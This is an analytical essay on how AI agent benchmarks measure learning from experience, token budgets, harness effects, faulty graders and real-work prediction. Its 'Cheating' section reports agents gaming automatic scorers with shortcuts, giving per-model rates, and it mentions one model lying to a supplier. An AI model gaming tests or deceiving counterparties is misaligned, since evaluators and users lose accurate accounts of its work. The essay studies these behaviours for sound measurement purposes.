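Suppose the shop's agent decides 100 refund requests in March and gets 50 right, then gets 70 out of 100 right in April. The agent may have learned from experience, or April's requests may have been easier. A tester can check by giving April's requests to a copy of the agent with an empty memory. If the copy gets 60 right, only 10 of the 20 additional correct decisions came from experience.

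*Gain* is an agent's score on later tasks with stored experience minus its score on the same tasks without it. If an agent scores 70 with stored experience and 60 without it, the gain is 10 points. Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement, which in this example is 100 − 60 = 40 points, so the result is 25%.

*Transfer* is the same difference on a new kind of task. If the agent gets 55 supplier invoices right with its notes on refunds and 50 without them, the transfer is 5 points. It can be negative, for instance if a habit of approving small refunds leads the agent to approve small overcharges. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with a physical or simulated body, similarly compares agents that complete two related basic tasks before a harder one with agents that attempt the harder one directly.

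*Forgetting* is the loss of an earlier ability after the agent has learned something else. Suppose a copy of the agent saved at the end of April gets 70 out of 100 new refund requests right. If the agent spends May on invoices and then gets 64 of the same requests right, forgetting has lowered its score by 6 percentage points. An agent with fixed weights can still forget, because newer notes can replace older ones or make them harder to find.

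However, agents should discard some lessons. In one test from *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early, mistaken beliefs even after being told their answers were wrong.

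Testers also need to vary the order of the tasks. If the invoice that reveals a supplier's new pricing comes just before the only task that requires that pricing, an agent with a very short memory will look like a good learner. Comparing agents with and without memory on the same tasks controls for differences in difficulty, but not for a lucky task order. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times and allowed the order to vary.

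Some memory benchmarks, such as LoCoMo, mainly ask questions about past conversations. A correct answer is weak evidence of learning, because an agent can remember a lesson and still not use it. In YC-Bench, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a rule and then broke it, even though it would have answered questions about the rule correctly. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) instead measures whether retained experience changes where an agent starts on a new research task, how it explores and what result it reaches.

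Current agents do learn, as measured by gain, but not very much. The best system that Asawa and colleagues tested, Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation left in its context, captured 25.4% of its room for improvement. The same model with a notepad captured 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system called ACE captured 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 per full run. The models date from the first half of 2026, but the result is a reason not to assume that a harness with more memory features learns more.

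### The Continual Learning Exam

The exam, released in October 2026, has 120 professional tasks with five levels each. More than 50 experts wrote them, covering 89 roles in 12 fields. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chips use an old version of an open-source processor core:

1. It compares the old core with the latest version and lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chips.
2. It uses the list to explain errors in one of the chip's counters.
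3. It adapts the missing fixes to the old core and tests them.
4. It works out which security fixes matter and prepares the evidence for approval.
5. It writes a notice of known faults for customers, including those with an even older chip.

An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. To pass, it has to satisfy every item on a checklist. The average checklist has 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth.

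Each agent works through all 120 tasks in one fixed order. Its weights stay the same, but its harness keeps any memories and skills it has stored. In Trial 1, the agent may submit once per level. In Trial 2, an agent whose submission fails is told the broad category of the problem and may revise its work and resubmit. Zhao, Tu and colleagues ran both trials with 17 combinations of harness and model.

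| Harness | Model | Levels passed, Trial 1 | Levels passed, Trial 2 | Whole tasks completed, Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.8% | 33.2% | 12.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.3% | 25.3% | 8.3% |
| Hermes-Agent | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
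| Hermes-Agent | Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 20.3% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Hermes-Agent | Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7% | 26.7% | 2.5% |
| Hermes-Agent | Hy3 | 20.3% | 27.3% | 10.0% |
| Hermes-Agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| Hermes-Agent | GLM 5.3 | 22.5% | 24.0% | 5.0% |
| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| OpenClaw | Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 14.5% | 21.2% | 6.7% |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Max | 18.2% | 19.8% | 1.7% |
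| OpenClaw | Hy3 | 9.8% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| OpenClaw | GLM 5.3 | 6.2% | 11.5% | 2.5% |

Sixteen of the 17 combinations did better in Trial 2, and the median gain across all 17 was 5.3 percentage points. Part of that improvement may be luck, because agents got a second attempt as well as feedback, as in AgencyBench.

Despite its name, the exam doesn't yet measure how much agents gain from experience, because no agent faced the later tasks with an empty memory. Zhao, Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the missing comparison, which would reset the harness before each task and hold everything else fixed.

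An agent that remembers nothing and has a 75% chance of passing each level it reaches would pass 46% of all levels and complete 24% of the tasks. Opus 5 passed 47.7% and completed 23.3%. Experience may have helped Opus 5 cope with the longer checklists at later levels, but an agent that learned nothing and found every level equally hard could score about the same.

Success rates between levels are just as ambiguous. In Trial 2, the median agent passed the second level in 55% of the tasks where it had passed the first, and the fifth level in 80% of those where it had passed the fourth. Agents might be learning as they go, but the tasks that an agent takes to the fourth level are mostly ones that suit it, so its success rate would probably rise even without learning.

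The harness made a large difference. All six models tested with both harnesses did better with Hermes-Agent than with OpenClaw, by an average of 11.4 points in Trial 2. Hermes-Agent may keep better notes, but it also used 1.9 times as many tokens, and the two harnesses differ in other ways. Newer models didn't always do better. With Hermes-Agent in Trial 2, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% of levels, fewer than its predecessor. The exam's results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

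An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash graded the submissions. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of 732 checklist items, but one wrong mark can fail a whole level. If the grader wrongly failed 3% of items at random, fewer than about 60% of perfect first-level submissions would pass. Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels in Trial 1, so the grader's errors must either cluster in a few submissions or mostly consist of passing items that should have failed.

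The exam's software could support a better test because it can start an agent at any level and supply the files from earlier levels. A tester could start two copies of an agent at the fourth level with identical files, one with its notes from the first three levels and one without. Any consistent difference in performance would come from the notes.

### Where experience helped, did nothing or did harm

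Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested agents with and without experience in *LifelongAgentBench*. The agents solved series of problems involving databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). To provide experience, the harness showed the agent a set number of records of its most recent successes before each problem.

| Model and environment | No records | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
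|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, database | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, database | 81% | 83% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, database | 82% | 77% | 71% | 72% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, operating system | 43% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge graph | 28% | 35% | 33% | Out of memory | Out of memory |

Records of earlier tasks greatly improved the small Llama model's results on database tasks, but on operating system tasks its results with 32 records were about the same as with none. Qwen did worse with records than without them. Zheng and colleagues blame irrelevant material and very long inputs.

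The smaller differences are uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, the small Llama scored 61% on databases with 16 records, in what looks like the same setting where it scored 75% here. If repeated runs can differ that much, Qwen's 11-point drop could be partly chance. The task order was also fixed, and all the models are old.

Even the large improvement may involve only modest learning. The small Llama's score doubled after a single record, perhaps because it learned the answer format from that record. Experience helped least on long problems. In the knowledge graph, success on two-step problems rose from 48% to 84% with 16 records, while success on problems of seven or more steps stayed below 20%.

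*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons could make an agent perform worse. In its benchmark, Trainee-Bench, an agent works as an intern in a simulated company. On Day 1, it receives feedback on each checkpoint it missed and writes lessons for itself. On Day 2, it does the same kinds of task with new details. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both lost 0.11 or more on easy tasks and gained 0.03 or 0.04 on hard ones.

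Fu and colleagues suggest that the lessons were too specific. An agent that forgot to attach a file on Day 1 might write a note about attachments and then fail on Day 2 because it missed a meeting. This fits Aampe's view that language models are poor at forming general concepts from experience. But no agent faced Day 2 without the lessons, so Day 2's tasks may simply have been harder, and both models were already old when the benchmark appeared. Hints written by people also raised GPT-4o's score on a set of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83, so it could use good advice.

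*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked mainly at token use. Agents did an easy task three times, then two variants of it. One agent, GenericAgent, used 199,000 tokens on average the first time and 64,000 the third. It used 96,000 and 140,000 on the variants, so some of the saving carried over to tasks whose answers it couldn't have memorised. An agent that gets the same result with fewer tokens has adapted in a way its owner would value.

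Jiang and colleagues also inserted unrelated tasks between the first attempt and a variant, which can reveal forgetting. GenericAgent's median token use still fell by 29%, while OpenClaw's rose by 22%. Jiang and colleagues call OpenClaw's learning "pseudo-evolution" because its median use hardly changed when it repeated a task. Yet its average use fell by 41%, so that judgment depends on how one treats a few token-heavy tasks. *SEA-Eval* did not include a run with memory switched off, so its controls are weaker than those in *LifelongAgentBench*.

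### Length, change and complexity

Only *LifelongAgentBench* and *Continual Learning Bench* measure learning well, because both compare the same agent with and without experience. The *Continual Learning Exam* is a better test of long-running work because its later levels depend on earlier work. *LifelongAgentBench* supplies fresh data for every problem, so an early mistake has no lasting effect.

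In all five benchmarks, a plan fixed at the start would often fail because the agent has to look things up first. Trainee-Bench also interrupts agents with meetings and gives them new assignments partway through. But an agent can do well on most of these tests by repeating what worked before. *Continual Learning Bench* is the exception because its database changes after the agent has learned it. An agent that never revises its lessons will make mistakes that an agent new to the database wouldn't.

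None of them measures how gain changes as the environment becomes more complex. When Trainee-Bench raised the number of tasks an agent handles at once from two to six, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 50% to 36%, but that experiment didn't involve stored lessons. Testers could adapt the database test by renaming the tables every 20, ten or five questions and measuring the gain each time. Each lesson would apply to fewer questions, so, as with EconEvals, they would need to compare the agent with a simple program, in this case one that relearns the names after every error. If the agent's gain fell much faster than the program's, or became negative, its old lessons would be hurting its performance.

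## What else a score contains

An agent with useful notes might beat a copy of itself with an empty memory by five or ten points. Differences of that size can also come from how much text the agent may use, which harness it runs in, whether it cheats, and whether the tasks and grader work properly.

### Token budgets

A *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write in a run. The run ends when the agent reaches the limit. An agent that was close to a solution can then score zero, the same as one that had made no progress. In the lamp shop, a budget that ran out on day 20 would leave the agent unable to respond to anything that happened in the last ten days.

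In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of this effect on a set of computer security tasks in *More compute, more capability*. The leading models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The increase is large because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The token count was proportional to the time a human would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so doubling a task's length multiplied the tokens it needed by 1.6 to 2. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert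 about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Tokens weren't the only limit, though. If they had been, a budget 20 times as large would have let agents complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so agents probably failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons, such as errors they never repaired.

The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI had estimated that horizons on its security tasks doubled every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had also found in earlier tests that newer models kept gaining at high budgets while older ones gained less. A benchmark with a small budget will therefore tend to underrate the newest models most.

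Larger token budgets don't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
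| Terminal-Bench (command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens did raise their scores by about 25%, according to AISI. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly moved even when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

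AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and may help less when feedback is missing, late or noisy. Aampe expects language models to fail under similar conditions. None of these benchmarks delays feedback in controlled steps, so AISI's suggestion remains untested.

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether feedback helps, using a control that AgencyBench lacked. They let each model submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. In the control runs, it learned only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

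The 16-point difference comes from feedback, but not necessarily from learning. A model told that its answer is wrong may just keep guessing for longer, and a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were closer, 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, perhaps because an agent that can run code already gets feedback from running it.

A benchmark should therefore report what each run cost, give scores at several budgets, and state whether scores were still rising at the largest budget. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued for reporting cost and showed that, on short programming exercises, simple strategies such as retrying a model could match more elaborate agents for less money.

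### Harnesses and repeated attempts

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant using old messages, saved web pages and bookings that contradict each other. In each harness, a model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model has no runs in one harness, so the total is 53,100 runs. For most tasks, a run passes only if it meets every criterion on a checklist. The table shows pass rates for the four best models and the weakest.

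| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 54.1% | 15.1% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 17.3% |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 20.3% |
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 58.7% | 18.8% |

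Averaged over models, the harnesses scored between 42.9% and 45.2%. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 0.4%. But these shares depend on which models are compared, and the gap between Luna and Astra is very large. Among the five best models, which are like the ones most buyers choose between, the model accounted for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%.

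The averages also hide interactions between models and harnesses. Astra beat Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but lost by 7.6 in Claude Code, so which model is better depends on the harness. Their overall gap is 0.6 points, less than one task in a hundred.

The effect has been much larger on other benchmarks, including the 37-point gap between Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them on the first try in OpenClaw, but 39.2% when it had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Much of the difference came from OpenClaw's library of recipes for common chores. On tasks without a matching recipe, most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it.

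A recipe is a plan that somebody wrote before the run, so the points it earns are not evidence of adaptation. ARC-AGI-3 is a different case, because there the better harness preserved what the model had learned during the game. ShellBench's five harnesses are all general-purpose products that let a model read files and run commands, which may be why their averages are so close. (Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, whose average was the highest by a hundredth of a point.)

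The harness also affects how many tokens an agent uses. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one harness and 4.8 million in another. If every run had been limited to one million tokens, more than half of those in the second harness would have ended early. Giving every agent the same token budget therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

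ShellBench's repeated attempts are useful for a separate reason. Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. In sets of three attempts at a task with the same settings, it passed at least once 75.1% of the time and all three times 48.8% of the time. If every task were equally hard for Astra and its attempts were independent, those two figures would be

at least once: 1 − (1 − 0.625)³ = 94.7%

all three times: 0.625³ = 24.4%.

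The published rates are enough to work out how often Astra passed exactly once or exactly twice.

| Passes in three attempts | If all tasks were equally hard | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Astra gets the same result every time on about three quarters of the tasks. A second attempt at the same task would pass about 86% of the time after a pass, but only about 23% of the time after a failure. The 62.5% mostly reflects a mix of tasks Astra can do reliably and tasks it can't do, rather than a five-in-eight chance of success on each task.

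A shop owner would want to know whether an agent always fails at certain kinds of job or sometimes fails at every kind. If it handles refunds correctly every time and always gets supplier invoices wrong, the owner can give it the refunds and keep doing the invoices. If it gets each kind of job right five times out of eight, the owner has to check everything.

Some agents are less predictable. Help Net Security reports that the best setup in MacAgentBench solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times. A higher score over several attempts is not evidence of learning in either benchmark, because more attempts raise the score even if each one starts from scratch.

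Each published score should therefore list the model, the harness and its version, and the level of reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* already lists a separate result for each pairing of model and agent software. More reasoning effort can raise or lower a score. In ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% at its lowest effort level to 48.9% at its highest, while Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. With three or more attempts per task, a benchmark can also report how often the agent passed at least once and how often it passed every time.

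### Cheating

An agent can sometimes pass an automatic scorer without doing the work the designers intended. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure gives the lowest horizon, counting it as a success gives the highest, and excluding it gives one in between. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. METR found that the horizon doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, so this difference equals more than a year of progress. The longest tasks in METR's original suite take people about 30 hours, so the two higher estimates probably also depend on extending the curve beyond most of the data.

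No way of scoring a cheating attempt is clearly right, because the attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't. Excluding it from the score assumes the model would have done about as well on that task as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck.

SWE-Marathon has 20 very large programming projects, such as rewriting an existing program in another language. Its designers estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 runs. Every combination passed fewer than 30% of its runs.

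Desai and colleagues then used a language model to help review every run for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempted shortcut, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained a clear one. None of those submissions passed. They describe the rates as lower bounds because the review can't catch cheating that leaves no trace. For the same reason, an agent could have cheated successfully without being noticed.

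GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 0.5%. None of the detected shortcuts earned a pass, so a model that submitted one lost any chance of passing that run honestly. The same behavior would raise its score on a benchmark with weaker checks. Two benchmarks could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders even if the models program equally well.

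Cheating poses the same problem for defining adaptation as Opus 5.5's lie to a supplier in Vending-Bench Arena. An agent that tries a task honestly, fails, and then looks for a way around the scorer has adapted only if "performance" means its score rather than the result the designers wanted.

Along with the headline score, benchmark developers should publish how many runs they reviewed for cheating, how they reviewed them and what share they flagged. They should also give two scores, one that counts flagged runs as failures and one that leaves them out. If the two scores are as far apart as METR's estimates were, readers shouldn't rely on either alone.

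### Faulty tasks and graders

A score can also be wrong when the agent behaves honestly. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give designers a checklist whose main questions include whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and whether the scorer records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. They found that such faults could distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

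One of their examples is τ-bench, in which an agent deals with customers under a company's rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks. Doing nothing is the simplest non-adaptive baseline, and without that comparison a reader could easily mistake a score of 40% for modest skill.

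Automatic graders also make mistakes. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, even though it was one of the models being tested. Koc and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of individual criteria without seeing the model's verdicts. Their judgments matched the model's on 250 of 278 criteria (89.9%).

People confirmed 186 of the grader's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so about one failing mark in five was a mistake. A single failing mark fails the whole task, so these mistakes can make agents look worse than they are. Mistaken passes can make them look better. If 6% of passing marks were wrong and the errors were independent, only about 61% of submissions with eight passing marks would actually meet all eight criteria. Mistakes probably cluster in particular submissions, so the true figure should be higher. Still, 89.9% agreement on single criteria doesn't mean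 that 89.9% of the final grades are right.

Koc and colleagues also had the grader mark 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. Inconsistent grading may therefore explain why Astra passed some tasks only once or twice in three attempts. Forty submissions are too few to estimate how many tasks this affected.

A score depends on the grading criteria, even when the grader applies them perfectly. In the restaurant task, a saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that a private party has booked it for the evening. Out of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because the note didn't name the files that settled the budget and the timing. The user had asked for this, so these attempts did fail to follow an instruction, but each failure counts as much as sending four people to a closed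 restaurant.

Koc and colleagues rescored the tasks without the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information. Astra rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and Luna from 18.8% to 38.4%, while Codex moved from fourth place among the harnesses to first. Dropping the criteria on sources seems reasonable for someone who cares only about the decision. Dropping the criteria on outdated information is harder to justify, because an agent that trusts an old web page over a newer email has failed to notice a change.

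Criterion labels can also be misleading. The safety criterion that agents failed most often on the public tasks requires a plan to ensure that someone picks a child up from school, and 79.5% of submissions failed it. A plan fails if it leaves the child waiting or if it never mentions the pickup, so the criterion partly measures whether the answer is complete.

Designers often discover such faults only after agents have tried the tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers plan regular new releases of their science benchmark and will retire tasks that turn out to be underspecified or too easy. This improves the benchmark, but it means scores can be compared only within the same release.

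Developers can also tune an agent to a benchmark's known tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues warned in 2024 that many agent benchmarks had no adequate set of held-out tasks, meaning tasks that developers never see. They argued that what to hold out depends on how general an ability the benchmark claims to measure. A test of adaptation would need to hold out kinds of disruption too, such as a courier strike. Otherwise, developers who know that a supplier always raises its price halfway through the month can write a harness that compares suppliers every morning, and the agent will pass without having to notice the increase.

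A report on a benchmark for long-running agents should give the version of the tasks, the score of an agent that does nothing, and how often people agree with the grader on both single criteria and whole runs. It should also separate scores for disruptions the agent's developers knew about from scores for those they didn't. An agent that copes with price rises its developers knew about, but not with a strike they didn't know about, has probably benefited more from their preparation than from its ability to adapt.

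## Whether scores predict success in real work

A benchmark can have sound tasks, agents that don't cheat and a large token budget, and still predict poorly how an agent will do in a job. A test has *predictive validity* if its scores predict results outside the test. Suppose two agents score 80% and 60% on a benchmark, then handle 40% and 30% of the jobs in a real shop correctly. The benchmark ranked the agents correctly, but its scores were twice their success rates in the shop. The owner could correct for this by halving every score, as long as the ratio stayed the same for later agents. If the next agent scored 90% but handled only 20% of the jobs correctly, halving its score would overestimate its success rate, and the benchmark would rank the worst of the three agents first.

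### OpenAI's own research tasks

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete tasks for its researchers without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring a model's training, 35% in launching a training run, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

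OpenAI sells these agents and judged the results itself. It explained its method in September, when it published similar figures for January to July. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can make the published success rate quite different from the true one. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

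The September figures also included tasks in which a researcher intervened. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so those success rates aren't comparable with November's.

Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warned that changes in these choices could explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For example, if half the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, the rates above would give an average of 52%. If researchers learned to delegate more monitoring, until it made up 80% of the tasks, the average would rise to 68% without any change in the agents. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder work, which could lower the average.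 OpenAI could check how much the mix of tasks affected the result by recalculating October's average with March's mix.

The figures also lack a human comparison. A skilled colleague might fail at some of the same requests, because they were confusing or the ideas behind them didn't work.

### Sixteen minutes or two hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon in real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends imply about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also argues that the gap is growing.

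The choice of 80% strongly affects this comparison. METR's curve can turn OpenAI's published rates into rough horizons if every task's length is at the midpoint of its group's range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
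| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than the 131-day doubling time METR found on its own tasks since 2023. The 80% horizon barely changed. These results support Naam's point that high reliability is improving slowly, but not a general claim that progress in real work is far behind progress on benchmarks. The estimate is crude because it is based on two success rates per month. The 80% figures are the weakest because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.

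Impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If 10% of the requests at OpenAI were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With October's slope, the 80% horizon would fall by almost two thirds, and the 50% horizon by only 29%. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, even if it succeeded at every other task.

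Naam raises his OpenAI estimate to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the lower, unadjusted figure is more informative for employers, who also have to deal with ambiguous requests and broken tools. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so it probably isn't comparable with Google's nine minutes.

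His benchmark horizons are extrapolations. The METR chart he uses ends at an 80% horizon of four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. He estimates horizons for newer models from Epoch AI's index of general capability, because the 80% horizon has doubled with each gain of about five points on that index. Using the measured four hours instead would reduce the gaps to factors of 15 and 27, although this compares newer models at OpenAI and Google with an older one from Anthropic.

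The human times differ as well. METR's times are for people new to a project, and an expert could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, a tenfold correction would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. Using the measured four-hour horizon as well would leave a gap of only 1.5 at OpenAI. This is the most generous case, because it applies the largest correction to every task and assumes no progress since Mythos. OpenAI's September post describes its estimate only as the time "a human would take", so the size of the correction is unknown.

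METR had already allowed for large gaps. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), argues that even if its absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to very capable agents within a decade. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by just under two years at METR's rate since 2023. Naam's claim that the gap is growing therefore matters more than its present size.

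Many forecasters moved in the opposite direction shortly before Naam's article. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how a METR report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project and others to expect very powerful AI sooner. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But METR measured that pace by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The report therefore does little to answer Naam's complaint that such scores are a poor guide to real work.

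### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index allows a more direct comparison, because it tests agents on projects that clients had paid people to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

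In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The agent receives a photograph and measurements, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic images of the new ring in two colours of gold. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1% and GPT-5 reached 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, as reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable, but no whole number of projects out of 240 produces that figure, whereas 38 projects make 15.8%.)

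Part of the increase may come from the harness. The three newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results. It could measure the models' own progress by rerunning an older model with the same setup.

Claude Opus 4.6's results can be used to test, without extrapolation, whether METR's time horizons predict success on freelance projects. METR measured the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, slightly longer than the median freelance project. If the horizon carried over, Opus 4.6 would have completed roughly half the projects, but it completed 4.17%. Even a horizon of five hours, the bottom of METR's range, would imply a success rate of about 38% on an 11.5-hour project, assuming that success declines with task length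 as steeply as it did for Opus 4.5.

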